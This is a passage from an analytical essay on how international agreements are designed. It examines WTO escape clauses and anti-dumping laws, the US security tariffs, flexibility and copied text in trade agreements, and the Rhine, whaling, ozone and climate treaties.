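Countries with an anti-dumping law were more likely to join the WTO, agreed to tighter limits on their tariffs and charged lower tariffs in practice. Kucik estimates that having such a law lowered the tariffs the average member charged by 30 percent, so a country that would otherwise charge 10 percent would charge about 7 percent.

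A simple comparison could mislead, because the influence may also run the other way. Kucik and Reinhardt found that WTO membership leads countries to adopt anti-dumping laws. A government that already plans to cut tariffs might also pass such a law first to reassure its industries. The three results held in statistical models that allow for reverse causation and for countries choosing whether to join the WTO.

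This is much stronger evidence than a count of treaties with escape clauses, because it concerns what countries did. But such corrections depend on assumptions about why some countries adopt the law and others do not. For example, foreign duties on a country's exports might prompt it to pass an anti-dumping law. If those duties also affected its tariffs in some other way, using them to explain adoption would not fully separate the law's effect on tariffs from the duties' effect.

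The findings concern whether a government has an anti-dumping law, not how often it uses it. Having the law may make governments willing to take a risk, as insurance can even for people who never claim. Kucik acknowledges that there is very little evidence that using anti-dumping consistently promotes trade. Estimates of how much a duty reduces the value of the targeted imports range from about a third to a half.

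Kucik nevertheless concludes that the benefits probably outweigh the costs, partly because joining the GATT or WTO raises a country's trade by about 40 percent, while anti-dumping reduces US trade by only about 2 percent. These figures are not really comparable, because the 40 percent is the benefit of membership as a whole, and many countries would have joined without any anti-dumping provision. A fair comparison would count only the trade gained from the extra members and tariff cuts that the provision made possible.

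Some of the tighter commitments may also reflect a change in the kind of flexibility countries use. Many WTO members charge tariffs well below their ceilings. A country with a ceiling of 30 percent and a tariff of 10 percent can triple the tariff without invoking an escape clause. Governments can instead use a trade remedy such as an anti-dumping duty, which requires a set procedure and is open to legal challenge. Busch and Pelc argue that they choose trade remedies when a surge in imports is large enough for them to prove injury.

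A country that adopts an anti-dumping law may therefore accept a lower tariff ceiling because it no longer needs such a wide gap between the ceiling and the tariffs it charges. Its ceiling could then fall without any increase in openness. Because this would not explain why these countries also charge lower tariffs, the result on actual tariffs is more persuasive than the result on ceilings.

### From compensation to legal review

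In Rosendorff and Milner's model, a government that uses an escape clause voluntarily compensates its partners because it wants them to trust it again. The international body only has to confirm the compensation and inform the other members. If the safeguard clause worked this way, governments that used it would regularly offer compensation.

Helfer summarises research by the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc, who found that the number of safeguards grew over time while compensation and retaliation declined until they played a trivial role. Members came to rely instead on what Pelc calls "appeals to exception". Under these, a government has to show that its circumstances meet certain criteria, such as serious injury to an industry, and other members can challenge its account before the WTO's judges.

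This contradicts the model's prediction that the international body would only need to record payments, since it also had to judge excuses. It does not contradict the broader claim that an escape clause must be burdensome to use, because gathering evidence and risking defeat in a legal case are also burdens. But a fee discourages every government whose gain from raising tariffs is small, while a legal test is meant to discourage only those without a good excuse. The test also requires a judge whom members will obey, rather than just a body to confirm payment, as in the model.

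In *Making and Bending International Rules*, Pelc argues that negotiators in very different fields have found similar ways to allow exceptions while preventing abuse. Under the WTO's safeguards agreement, for example, a government that has protected an industry must wait as long as the protection lasted before protecting it again. Kyle Bagwell and Robert Staiger show that such a limit can leave governments better off on average. Only the government knows how much pressure it is under, and it has less reason to exaggerate if using the clause now means losing it for the next few years.

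Legal review worked, but slowly, against the American steel tariffs of 2002. The United States imposed safeguard tariffs of up to 30 percent that March and planned to keep them for three years. The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, ruled against the tariffs in November 2003. The European Union was ready to retaliate against about $2 billion of American exports, and the United States removed the tariffs in December. By then it had protected its steel industry for 21 months without providing compensation.

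### The security exception and the tariffs of 2025 and 2026

In 2018 the United States again imposed tariffs on steel, this time at 25 percent, but it cited national security instead of injury from imports. Article XXI of the GATT allows a member to take action it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another emergency in international relations. The article requires no compensation or proof of injury and sets no time limit.

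Governments had used this exception sparingly for decades, although using it carried no formal penalty. They occasionally stretched it, as when Sweden cited security to justify import quotas on shoes in 1975. The most likely reason for their restraint is that each government expected others to copy any abuse. That expectation was enough to restrain them as long as they cared more about keeping the exception narrow than about using it.

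Several countries argued that the 2018 US tariffs were really safeguards, which would have allowed them to retaliate. In 2023, WTO panels rejected this argument in cases against China and Turkey because the United States had not invoked the safeguard rules. By choosing a different clause, the United States avoided giving other countries a legal right to retaliate under those rules, although it still faced retaliation.

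In 2019, a panel ruled in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia that WTO judges could decide whether an emergency in international relations existed. In December 2022, panels applied that ruling to the American steel tariffs and found no such emergency. The United States rejected the rulings and appealed. But it had been blocking appointments to the Appellate Body, which since December 2019 had lacked the three members needed to hear a case. Under WTO rules, a ruling does not become binding while an appeal is pending, so the appeal stopped the process indefinitely. The EU, China and others have set up a substitute arbitration procedure, but it binds only those who join, and the United States has not joined.

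In April 2025, the United States announced much broader tariffs of at least 10 percent on imports from most countries, with higher rates for many, citing its trade deficit as a national emergency. When China complained to the WTO about tariffs imposed earlier that year, the United States replied that WTO judges could not review questions of national security.

These events fit the prediction that governments will use an escape clause more when they lose less by using it. But they are weak evidence that the loss of the appeals body caused the change, because the United States imposed the 2018 steel tariffs while that body was still hearing cases. The effect would have been the same if the American government had come to value the existing trade rules less. In the worked example, a government that values future cooperation at 2 instead of 6 will quit rather than pay a fee of 5, even if someone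 can collect it. An escape clause is designed for a government that wants to return to the agreement after a bad period, and it can't keep a government that wants different terms from leaving.

Other countries' responses depended heavily on their bargaining power. China retaliated until tariffs on both sides exceeded 100 percent, and the two governments then agreed to reduce them. The EU prepared retaliation but suspended it, and in July accepted a 15 percent tariff on most of its exports. Many smaller economies did not retaliate. Anti-dumping shows a similar inequality. Kucik notes that developing countries are targeted more often, largely because they cannot credibly threaten to respond. When no court sets the penalty for using an escape clause, a large economy can use one against a small economy with little consequence.

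Most members continued to apply WTO tariffs to each other, so world trade did not break down as it would in the two-country model, where one unpunished defection ends cooperation for good. With many parties, one large member can stop observing the rules while the rest still gain from keeping them, although each further defection would reduce that gain.

In February 2026, the US Supreme Court imposed a limit that the WTO could not, ruling that the emergency law behind the broadest tariffs did not authorise the president to impose tariffs. The administration replaced them with a tariff under a 1974 law on balance-of-payments problems, which allows rates of up to 15 percent for 150 days unless Congress extends them. The ruling concerned the division of power between the president and Congress, not US obligations to its trading partners. Congress could still authorise the same tariffs, and no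 foreign government would receive compensation.

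## Regional and bilateral trade agreements

The WTO has only one set of rules, but researchers can compare hundreds of preferential trade agreements, in which two or more countries give each other better access to their markets than they give everyone else. Governments negotiate each agreement's tariff cuts, escape clauses and dispute procedures together, so researchers can see how these choices are related.

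Much of this research uses the Design of Trade Agreements database (DESTA). According to DESTA's *Project description*, its researchers had coded more than 710 agreements by hand as of October 2020. *The Politics of Trade Agreement Design* (Baccini, Dür and Elsig, 2015) used an earlier version with 587 agreements from 1945 to 2009 and about 100 pieces of information on each.

They measured depth by counting 48 kinds of provision, such as opening service industries to foreigners, protecting patents or letting foreign companies bid for government contracts. No agreement scored above 40, and 147 scored zero. Because a simple count weights all provisions equally, they also built an index that gives rare ones more weight. The two measures correlated at 0.94.

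The main measure of flexibility is the number of escape clauses an agreement has, out of four. These allow safeguards, anti-dumping duties, duties to offset foreign subsidies, and the suspension of tariff cuts when a country has trouble paying for its imports. All four appear in 260 agreements, while 73 agreements have none. A separate measure is how long countries have to phase out their tariffs, which ranges from zero to 25 years.

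In counting escape clauses, Baccini and colleagues assume that if an agreement does not mention anti-dumping duties, a member that imposes them is breaking it. This is debatable, because WTO members may take the silence to mean that they keep their WTO right to impose such duties. An agreement that scores zero could then be as flexible in practice as one that scores four.

### Deeper agreements and their escape clauses

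With other factors held constant, the deepest agreements were 63 percentage points more likely than the shallowest to have all four escape clauses, and they allowed about eight more years to phase out tariffs. The link between depth and escape clauses remained when Baccini and colleagues left out the 147 agreements with no depth, used another researcher's data, or accounted for agreements becoming both deeper and more flexible over time.

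There are two likely reasons for the link. Governments may promise more when they can suspend the promise under pressure, as in the escape clause model. Lobbying may also explain it. A deeper agreement exposes more industries to foreign competition, and industries that cannot block it will press for escape clauses. The clauses would then be a concession to domestic producers and might do little to solve a problem the countries share. Baccini and colleagues think negotiators usually decide how ambitious an agreement will be before they discuss its escape clauses. That order fits the lobbying explanation better, but they did not test whether negotiations follow it.

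Governments also restrict the escape clauses they include. Some agreements allow safeguards only while tariffs are being phased out, and others apply WTO rules to anti-dumping duties. Baccini and colleagues call these restrictions "flexibility strings" and counted up to six per agreement. Agreements with more escape clauses had more strings, even after the researchers excluded agreements without escape clauses. Exporters have good reason to want strings. During South Korea's negotiations with the United States, for example, Korean carmakers lobbied for changes to American law that would make anti-dumping duties harder to impose.

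*Depth versus rigidity in the design of international trade agreements* (Johns, 2014) argues that depth makes an agreement less stable and full compliance less likely. Rigidity also makes an agreement less stable, but it makes full compliance more likely. An agreement that is both deep and rigid is therefore at particular risk of breaking down, so Johns expects deep agreements to be flexible and shallow ones to be rigid.

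The data on escape clauses fit this prediction, but the data on strings fit it less well. Among agreements with the same number of escape clauses, the deeper ones had more strings. If strings are a form of rigidity, deeper agreements are more rigid in this respect.

However, Johns's prediction applies only to agreements with similar benefits from freer trade. Suppose, for simplicity, that an agreement survives if its depth and rigidity add up to no more than its benefits. With benefits of 10, countries could choose a depth of 4 and a rigidity of 6, or a depth of 7 and a rigidity of 3. With benefits of 20, they could choose a depth of 12 and a rigidity of 8. The last agreement is the deepest and most rigid of the three, even though there is a trade-off at each level of benefits. Baccini and colleagues accounted for trade between members and the size of their economies, but these are only rough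 guides to what members gain from an agreement. Their result on strings therefore complicates Johns's argument but does not refute it.

### Domestic politics and unequal power

The link between depth and escape clauses is weaker among democracies. Baccini and colleagues explain this with an argument from the political scientist Daniel Kono. Voters punish politicians for high tariffs, so democratic governments prefer to protect industries with measures few voters notice, such as anti-dumping duties. Democratic governments therefore want escape clauses even in shallow agreements. An autocracy can use ordinary trade barriers under a shallow agreement, so it needs escape clauses only when a deep agreement rules out those barriers.

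| Average number of escape clauses, out of four | Shallow agreements | Deep agreements |
|---|---|---|
| All members are democracies | 2.88 | 3.57 |
| At least one member is not | 1.95 | 3.64 |

The difference is partly because no agreement can score above four and democracies start closer to that limit. The limit does not fully explain it, because between shallow and deep agreements, democracies' scores rise by 62 percent of the distance to four, compared with 82 percent for the other group.

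The 2001 conjectures don't predict this pattern, because they describe problems between states and leave out domestic politics. Two pairs of countries with the same cooperation problem may choose different provisions because the governments in one pair have to win elections.

Unequal bargaining power could also affect design. A large country that has little to fear from a small partner's exports may not bother with escape clauses, and the small partner may be too weak to insist on them. Depth and flexibility would then be unrelated in agreements between rich and poor countries. Baccini and colleagues found no significant difference in the link between depth and flexibility between those agreements and the rest. This is evidence against that effect of power, but it doesn't rule out others. A large country could also dictate the whole agreement, including its escape clauses, without changing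 the link.

More recent data also link democracy to the content of trade agreements. The World Trade Institute's *Trade Agreements and Democratic Governance* (2026) describes a dataset of 792 agreements, which researchers coded partly by hand and partly with machine learning. Agreements with a higher proportion of democratic members tend to have more provisions on issues such as transparency, public participation and individual rights. Europe leads in including them. But the EU reuses nearly identical chapters across agreements, so some of this pattern may come from copying rather than from new decisions by each set of governments.

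### How much of the text is copied

A trade agreement that Canada and Peru signed in 2008 includes lists headed "Schedule of Colombia". Canada was negotiating with Colombia at around the same time, and someone apparently pasted in the wrong text. Allee and Elsig (2015), in *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied-and-Pasted?*, use this mistake to introduce the idea that states copy text from other agreements, the main rival to the idea that they design each one deliberately.

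Allee and Elsig compared each of 211 English-language bilateral trade agreements with the others in the set from the same year or earlier. They counted any run of at least five identical words as a match. On average, an agreement shared 58 percent of its text with the one it most resembled, and the median was 69 percent. Six agreements shared more than 95 percent. When they counted only whole matching sentences, the average overlap fell by just 10 percent.

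When governments draft trade agreements, they mostly copy from their own agreements. Albania's 2003 agreements with Bosnia and Herzegovina and with Moldova are 99 percent the same. The European Free Trade Association, a group that includes Norway and Switzerland, signed agreements with Estonia and Latvia in 1995 that are 97 percent the same. In almost every pair of agreements that overlap by 85 percent or more, one party had signed both.

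At least 100 agreements take 80 percent or more of their content from a single earlier treaty, according to the abstract of a later version, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied and Pasted?* (2019). Copying is most common among governments with little capacity to draft their own text and among powerful states that want to spread their preferred rules.

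These percentages measure wording, and a small change in wording can greatly change what an agreement does. If negotiators copy a safeguard clause but change its time limit from three years to ten, almost all of the text stays the same. The 2015 comparison also left out most annexes, which contain the tariff schedules, and the longest agreements, which the software could not handle. It may therefore overstate how similar the agreements are in substance.

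Copying is still a serious problem for the statistical evidence because copies are not independent evidence, which is also a concern with Koremenos's sample. Baccini and colleagues reply that a template probably contains depth, escape clauses and strings together, so copying it would preserve the relationships between them. But if governments copied a deep template with four escape clauses fifty times and a shallow template with none fifty times, the hundred agreements would show a perfect correlation between depth and flexibility based on only two original designs. Allee and Elsig mention research by Baccini, Dür and Yoram Haftel that sorts postwar trade agreements into just three models, one European, one American and one used mainly among developing countries.

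### Copying as a rational choice

A defender of rational design can reply that copying a clause that works is sensible. Suppose a tailored clause would be worth 10 to the parties and a standard one 8, but the resources spent drafting and negotiating the tailored clause would reduce its net value to 7. The parties would do better to copy. The theory already assumes that negotiation takes resources, so it can accommodate this choice.

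This reply defends the assumption that states act sensibly, but it gives less support to the conjectures. If governments copy to save effort, their clauses will suit the problems of whoever wrote the original and will match their own problems less closely than the conjectures predict. Copying supports the conjectures only if governments choose which text to copy according to the problem they face. There is some evidence that provisions vary with circumstances. In a separate study of nearly 600 trade agreements, Allee and Elsig (2015) found stronger procedures for settling disputes in agreements that were deep or had many members.

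*Boilerplate in International Trade Agreements*, by Peacock, Milewicz and Snidal (who also co-wrote the 2001 conjectures with two others), tests why governments copy standard text into trade agreements. It examines labour and environmental clauses in a sample of 348 agreements and counts two clauses as sharing standard text if their similarity score is at least 0.5, where 1 means identical wording.

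The results favoured the explanation that governments copy treaty text to save effort over the explanation that rich countries impose their wording on others. If governments copy to save effort, they should reuse familiar text, and clauses that are already popular should attract more copying. Agreements with no member in common had 80 percent lower odds of sharing standard text in labour clauses and 88 percent lower odds in environmental clauses. If rich countries impose their wording, copying should be more common where they take part, but having rich members made no significant difference in the main analysis.

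This evidence against power as an explanation is limited. If the strongest and weakest governments both copy heavily, as Allee and Elsig argue, comparing rich countries with others could miss the pattern. Most of the labour and environmental clauses were also vague and unenforceable, so powerful states had little reason to fight over them. Peacock and colleagues themselves say that power may matter more for binding clauses. They mention that when Britain sought trade deals after leaving the EU, some prospective partners demanded that it drop the EU's standard human rights clauses.

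The results also don't show whether governments reuse clauses as a sensible way to save effort or simply from habit, since both would produce the same pattern. A better test is whether governments replace a standard clause that turns out badly, as they should if they copied it because it worked rather than from habit. Allee and Elsig describe a study of government bond contracts in which Mitu Gulati and Robert Scott interviewed lawyers and found that standard clauses survived even after unexpected events had cast doubt on them. If treaty negotiators behave the same way, many escape clauses may remain in use long after the reasons for them have gone.

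Simon Wuethrich found that six model texts published by international institutions for investment treaties had little influence on the treaties states signed. Negotiators may have judged the models unsuitable, or they may mainly reuse text they already know instead of looking for the best available.

The most direct test for flexibility would be to compare pairs of agreements with nearly identical wording and see what the negotiators changed. If they rewrote the safeguard clause when the new partner's exports were less predictable, that would support F1, even if the rest of the text was the same. If they changed only the names and dates, that would support copying. Peacock and colleagues did not study flexibility clauses and leave open how these clauses relate to copying.

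Language models could make such a test practical on a large scale. In *Measuring the Depth of Trade Agreements with Large Language Models*, Cortina Escudero and Dür (2026) gave the full texts of hundreds of trade agreements to a fairly small open-source model, and its scores closely matched DESTA's rankings of depth. This shows that a model can reproduce the work of human coders on one measure, but because both methods rely on the text, the match does not show that either captures how far governments changed their behaviour.

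### The three flexibility conjectures

Baccini and colleagues also report more direct evidence on F3, the 2001 conjecture that agreements are less flexible when more parties are involved. The number of members, which ranged from 2 to 91, had no significant relationship with escape clauses or with the time allowed for tariff cuts. They mistakenly describe F3 as predicting more flexibility, but their results support neither version.

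F1 predicts more flexibility when the future is harder to foresee. The closest measure in the data is whether all of an agreement's members had become democracies within the previous ten years, on the theory that new democracies face more uncertainty. Agreements among these new democracies had no more escape clauses than others, and their periods for phasing out tariffs were shorter, the opposite of what F1 implies. They also had fewer strings, as Baccini and colleagues expected. A recent change of political system is a crude measure of uncertainty about trade, so these results do not refute F1, but they give it little support.

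The strongest finding from the trade agreements, that deep ones have more escape clauses, gives some indirect support to F2, which links flexibility to distribution problems, because deeper agreements create more losers. But the losers in the lobbying explanation are industries within each country, whereas F2 concerns disputes between countries, which DESTA does not measure directly. The finding therefore links depth to flexibility, a relationship that is not among the sixteen conjectures.

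## Pollution, ozone and climate treaties

Two countries that trade with each other can each answer a tariff with one of their own. Victims of pollution often can't retaliate in kind. The Netherlands lies at the mouth of the Rhine, so nothing it puts into the river reaches France or Switzerland. To get cleaner water from them, it has to offer or threaten something else.

In *Situation Structure and Institutional Design*, Mitchell and Keilbach (2001) argue that the form of an environmental agreement depends on whether the countries that cause the harm also suffer from it. When they do (symmetric harm), Mitchell and Keilbach expect a narrow agreement based on reciprocity, in which each country restrains itself as long as the others do. When some countries cause the harm and others suffer from it (asymmetric harm), they expect linkage, in which other issues are brought into the bargain. Victims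 that are stronger than the polluters will tend to coerce them with penalties, while weaker victims will tend to pay the polluters.

### Why the victim may have to pay

Suppose two countries share a lake. Polluting it saves a country 3 but does 2 worth of harm to each country. If both pollute, each saves 3 and suffers 4, for a net loss of 1. If neither pollutes, each gets 0. If only one pollutes, it gains 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The earlier formula gives a minimum discount factor of (1 − 0)/(1 + 1), or 0.5. Countries that care at least that much about the future can keep the lake clean just by threatening to go back to polluting if the other does.

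An upstream country might save 3 by polluting a river and suffer no harm, while the downstream country loses 5. The upstream country has no reason to stop, however much it values the future. If the downstream country paid it 4 to stop, both would be better off by 1. A penalty of 4 would also stop the pollution, but it would leave the upstream country 3 worse off than with no treaty, so that country would not willingly join a treaty that included one.

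Restricting membership, M1's remedy, would not help either, because an agreement among the victims leaves the polluter free to continue. Koremenos and colleagues add that if victims offer to pay polluters, each victim may leave the paying to the others, and the offer can attract polluters who want money for restraint they would have shown anyway.

Paying polluters to cut emissions can even encourage pollution. Under a Kyoto Protocol scheme, chemical factories in China and India earned credits for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that is a by-product of making a refrigerant. The credits were so valuable that factories had a reason to make more refrigerant just to destroy more HFC-23. The European Union stopped accepting these credits in 2013.

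### Salt in the Rhine

Mitchell and Keilbach apply their argument to pollution of the Rhine, whaling and the ozone layer. The Rhine dispute was mainly about salt from French potash mines in Alsace, which damaged Dutch drinking water and crops. In a 1976 convention, France agreed to put some of the salt underground instead of in the river. The Netherlands, which suffered most, paid the largest share of the cost, 34 percent. France and West Germany paid 30 percent each, and Switzerland paid 6 percent.

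France signed in return for the money but did not act promptly. People in Alsace objected to salt being injected underground there, and in 1979 the French government withdrew the convention from parliament. The Dutch recalled their ambassador in protest. The convention came into force only in 1985.

Koremenos and colleagues count Mitchell and Keilbach's study as strong support for both S2 and S3, the conjectures that distribution and enforcement problems lead to wider scope. The Rhine case is better evidence for S2 than for S3. Without a payment, no agreement to clean up the river would have benefited France, so there was no shared bargain for it to cheat on. The payment was meant to make an agreement acceptable to France.

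### Threats against whalers

Whaling began as a symmetric problem, because most of the countries that signed the 1946 whaling convention hunted whales, and each country's catch left fewer for the others. They agreed on catch limits and did not link them to other issues.

The problem changed as countries that did not hunt whales, or had stopped, joined the convention and sought to end commercial whaling. In 1982 they had enough votes to adopt a moratorium. They had no whaling of their own to resume in retaliation if others kept hunting, but the United States could threaten to restrict whaling countries' access to fish in American waters and to ban imports of their fish. Japan had lodged a formal objection that exempted it from the moratorium, but agreed to withdraw it under this pressure.

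This fits the prediction that strong victims coerce, but it does not clearly support S3, because the penalties were in American law and the whaling convention's scope stayed narrow. Someone who coded only the treaty's text would record a strong conflict of interest and no linkage. The threat also weakened as American boats took over the fishing in American waters, since foreign fleets had less access left to lose. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993 under its own objection, and Japan left the convention in 2019.

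The whaling and Rhine cases also expose a gap in the 2001 framework. S2 and S3 predict wider scope but not whether states will use rewards or punishments. Mitchell and Keilbach argue that this depends on the relative strength of victims and polluters, but Koremenos and colleagues chose to leave power out of the framework.

### Payments and trade bans in the ozone treaties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 combines reciprocity, penalties and payments. Rich countries made and used most of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The problem was fairly symmetric among them, and they promised each other that they would halve their use of the main chemicals. Many poorer countries used little but expected to use much more as they grew richer, and they cared less about the damage. The protocol gave them ten extra years to comply.

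It also banned members from trading the controlled chemicals with non-members. Countries benefit from a thicker ozone layer whether or not they join, but the ban meant that those who stayed out could not buy these refrigerants from members. The negotiators used exclusion to bring countries in, whereas under M1, states would use it to keep unreliable partners out.

China and India still stayed out at first. In 1990 the members created a fund to pay for poorer countries' switch to other chemicals, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every UN member has since joined.

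It is impossible to tell from a single treaty how much of this success was due to the fund and how much to the trade ban, especially as chemical companies were developing substitutes at the same time. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic*, a study of 647 environmental agreements, found that those with provisions restricting economic activity were later amended more and attracted more new members. It attributes this to companies in countries outside an agreement pressing their governments to join. The pattern could also arise if governments write trade restrictions mainly into agreements that they already expect to expand.

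The ozone treaties also have an unusual rule for changing their terms. A two-thirds majority of members can vote to speed up cuts in a chemical already listed, and the decision binds all of them, but adding a new chemical requires an amendment that each country must ratify. The rule has let members adjust the treaty as the science developed. This fits F1, which links uncertainty to flexibility, but contradicts V3, which predicts that states facing an uncertain future will insist on vetoes. The two conjectures are hard to satisfy together because a veto that protects a country from unwelcome changes also makes the treaty harder to adapt.

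### Climate agreements from 1992 to Paris

Governments have redesigned the climate regime several times, so researchers can see how its provisions changed while the subject and most participants stayed the same.

| Agreement | Duties | Flexibility | Central bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN climate convention, 1992 | Rich countries should take the lead, with no binding cuts | Exit on one year's notice | Annual conference and secretariat |
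| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Rich countries must cut emissions by an average of 5.2% from 1990 levels by 2008–12 | New targets for each period and a choice of ways to meet them | Expert reviews and a board to approve projects in poorer countries |
| Bonn and Marrakesh agreements, 2001 | Same targets on paper, but about 2% after new credits for forests and farmland | No ceiling on buying credits abroad | A committee that can penalise countries for missing targets |
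| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Every country sets its own target | New targets every five years and a free choice of means | Expert reviews and a committee that cannot penalise |

The convention and both later treaties were open to all countries, as one would expect when every large polluter matters. Membership changed mainly in who had obligations. Kyoto set targets for fewer than 40 countries, but Paris requires every member to submit one. Centralization increased until 2001 and then decreased, while flexibility increased at almost every step.

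F1 would attribute the growing flexibility to uncertainty. But uncertainty and flexibility are both so common that finding them in the same treaty is only weak evidence for F1. *Rational design in motion* (Thompson 2010) therefore examines governments' motives in the climate talks of 1995 to 2001, using meeting records, government papers and interviews with negotiators. If F1 is right, this evidence should show that governments worried that uncertainty would prevent an agreement, considered flexibility as a remedy and bargained over which kind to adopt.

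Thompson compared this account with two others. If power explains the design, the strongest states should get the amount of flexibility they want. If governments mainly want to avoid the burden of cutting emissions, those with the heaviest burden should push hardest for flexibility.

### Uncertainty and the Kyoto Protocol

Before Kyoto, governments did not know how severe global warming would be, which regions it would harm most or what different policies would achieve, so advisers to the American government recommended flexibility. Britain's environment minister wanted to be able to review the targets as events changed. Every proposal delegations submitted called for regular reviews based on the latest science.

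Kyoto also introduced a kind of flexibility that the 2001 framework did not cover. A country could meet its target by cutting emissions at home, planting forests that absorb carbon dioxide, paying for projects abroad or buying unused allowances from other countries with targets. Thompson calls this "means flexibility". If cutting a tonne of emissions costs a country $50 at home and $20 abroad, it will start by buying credits. If a new technology then lowers the domestic cost to $10, the country can switch to cutting at home without renegotiating or suspending its obligations.

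Thompson concludes that F1 explains Kyoto well, with some exceptions. The EU and the United States faced much the same scientific uncertainty, but the EU wanted a common list of mandatory policies and limits on buying credits, and the United States opposed both. Some governments also used uncertainty as a bargaining tactic. Saudi Arabia, an oil exporter, wanted an economic and environmental assessment of every proposal before negotiations began. As a binding treaty became more likely, oil exporters and large users of fossil fuels emphasised the unknowns more. A researcher who measures uncertainty by what negotiators say will therefore partly measure their dislike of the treaty.

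Thompson argues that governments were not simply minimising their burdens, since Canada agreed to cut its emissions by 6 percent and the United States by 7 percent. This argument is weaker than it looks, because five months before Kyoto the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that set limits for rich countries alone. American negotiators could therefore accept a demanding target without much prospect of having to meet it. The EU's behaviour is better evidence, because it accepted the largest cut, 8 percent, while arguing for limits on the credits that would have made the cut cheaper.

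### How Russia doubled its allowance

The Kyoto Protocol left open how far countries could rely on credits and forests to meet their targets. By the time countries settled this in 2001, they had better estimates of what their targets would require, and the burden looked heavier for the United States, Canada and Japan than for most of Europe. Those three countries and Russia pushed for more flexibility. Russia renewed its demands after the United States abandoned the protocol in March 2001, because the spare allowances Russia had hoped to sell were worth less without American demand.

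The American withdrawal also gave some of the remaining countries more bargaining power. Kyoto could enter into force only when countries responsible for 55 percent of rich countries' emissions had ratified it. The United States accounted for 36.1 percent, which left 63.9 percent, only 8.9 points more than the treaty needed. Russia, with 17.4 percent, could now block the treaty alone, and Japan and Canada, with 8.5 and 3.3 percent, could block it together.

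Japan, Canada and Russia used this leverage in Bonn to obtain annual forest allowances of 12 million, 13 million and 17.6 million tonnes of carbon. The next largest, Germany's, was 1.24 million. In Marrakesh four months later, Russia threatened not to ratify and had its allowance raised to 33 million. The EU had proposed that countries meet no more than half of their targets through credits from abroad, but the final text set no ceiling. Russia ratified in 2004, and the protocol entered into force the following year.

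A statistical study would count the 2001 agreements as support for F1, because Koremenos (2005) codes pollution treaties as highly uncertain and these agreements added flexibility. But Thompson's evidence suggests that most of that flexibility came from holdouts seeking easier terms. This is a serious reason for caution about the correlations reported for larger samples, although one case cannot show how often they mislead.

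The 2001 bargain also matches F2, which predicts more flexibility when countries disagree about who should gain. But the reasoning behind F2 is that states bargain less hard over terms they can reopen later, and in 2001 they bargained harder than ever. Some of the new flexibility was just a weaker obligation. Credit for existing forests mainly reduces what a country must do, whereas being able to choose between planting trees and closing power stations helps it respond to surprises.

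Thompson suggests refining F1. When uncertainty affects everyone, as with the basic science of warming, states should want to be able to renegotiate the whole agreement. When it affects some countries more than others, they should want provisions that let individual members adjust. The climate talks moved roughly in this direction, but Thompson derived the idea from those same talks, so they are not an independent test of it.

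### From Kyoto to Paris

Kyoto's penalties were easy to avoid. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30 percent. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, gave notice in December 2011 and left a year later, about two weeks before the first period ended. Japan and Russia stayed in the protocol but refused targets for the second period.

*A Tale of Two Architectures* (2012) describes how governments could then either continue with Kyoto's top-down approach, which let countries decide how to meet their commitments but not what form the commitments took, or adopt a bottom-up approach in which each country defined its own commitments. In Paris they mostly chose the bottom-up approach, but added common reporting rules and a duty to submit a new target every five years.

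Changes in uncertainty do not explain this choice well. Scientists were much surer in 2015 than in 1997 that human activity was warming the planet, and governments had far more experience with climate policy. Other things being equal, F1 would predict a less flexible agreement in 2015 than in 1997, but the 2015 agreement was more flexible.

Disagreement over who should act explains more. China's emissions had overtaken those of the United States, which would not accept binding cuts that exempted China. China and India would not accept cuts imposed from outside. Self-chosen targets let each government sign without giving up its position. On the last day of the talks, the United States also insisted on changing one "shall" to "should" in the sentence on rich countries' targets, because a new legal duty to cut emissions might have required the Senate's approval.

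In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, Keohane and Victor (2010) predicted that attempts to build one comprehensive and effective climate regime would probably fail. They expected a loose set of separate arrangements to persist, and argued that under high uncertainty these could adapt better than any single treaty that was politically possible. The Paris Agreement leaves most of the substance to national governments, so its almost universal membership does not clearly contradict their prediction. Some important climate rules are in other treaties. In 2016, for example, governments amended the Montreal Protocol to reduce HFCs, a family of potent greenhouse gases.

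### American withdrawals from the climate agreements

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. President Trump announced the first withdrawal in June 2017, but the agreement's waiting period and notice period delayed it until 4 November 2020, the day after he lost the presidential election. President Biden rejoined in February 2021, so the country was outside for only 107 days. Trump gave notice again when he returned to office in January 2025. The waiting period had expired by then, so only the one-year notice period applied, and the withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026.

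The waiting period made the first of the two withdrawals take almost as long as a presidential term, which gave voters a chance to reverse it. Once the period has run out, it no longer offers this protection.

In January 2026, Trump also ordered the United States to withdraw from the 1992 convention. Withdrawal requires a year's notice, so the country will remain a party until at least January 2027. Leaving the convention would be harder to undo, because only its members can belong to the Paris Agreement and American lawyers disagree about whether a future president could rejoin the convention without a new Senate vote.

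### Amendment rules in 400 treaty texts

The ozone and climate treaties have no end date, which is typical of major environmental treaties. Boockmann and Thurner (2006), in *Flexibility provisions in multilateral environmental treaties*, examined 400 texts concluded since the Second World War, of which 102 were separate treaties and the rest were protocols, annexes and other additions. None of them had an end date. End dates are much more common in Koremenos's sample, probably because it includes bilateral agreements.

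These multilateral treaties get their flexibility largely from amendment rules. A third of the main treaties let a qualified majority, usually two-thirds or three-quarters, adopt a change. Another 39 percent specify no procedure, so under general treaty law every member must agree.

Technical additions are easier to change than the treaties themselves. For appendices to annexes, 58 percent of the texts allow adoption by majority, and in 71 percent an amendment takes effect automatically unless enough members object. Only 3 percent of main treaties have such an automatic procedure. This difference is consistent with F1, because a list of banned chemicals goes out of date faster than a promise to protect the sea. It also lets governments keep control of their main obligations.

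Majority rule often takes less control away from countries than it seems to. In 17 texts, a majority can adopt an amendment that needs no ratification, and 16 of these let a country that objects opt out.

Boockmann and Thurner also argue against making treaties too easy to amend, because countries will then hesitate to make investments that depend on them. A 1954 treaty limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, while its 1973 successor required new tankers to have separate ballast water tanks. Shipowners cannot recover the money spent on such tanks if other countries later abandon the rules. But if a treaty is too hard to renegotiate, more countries will break it when circumstances change.

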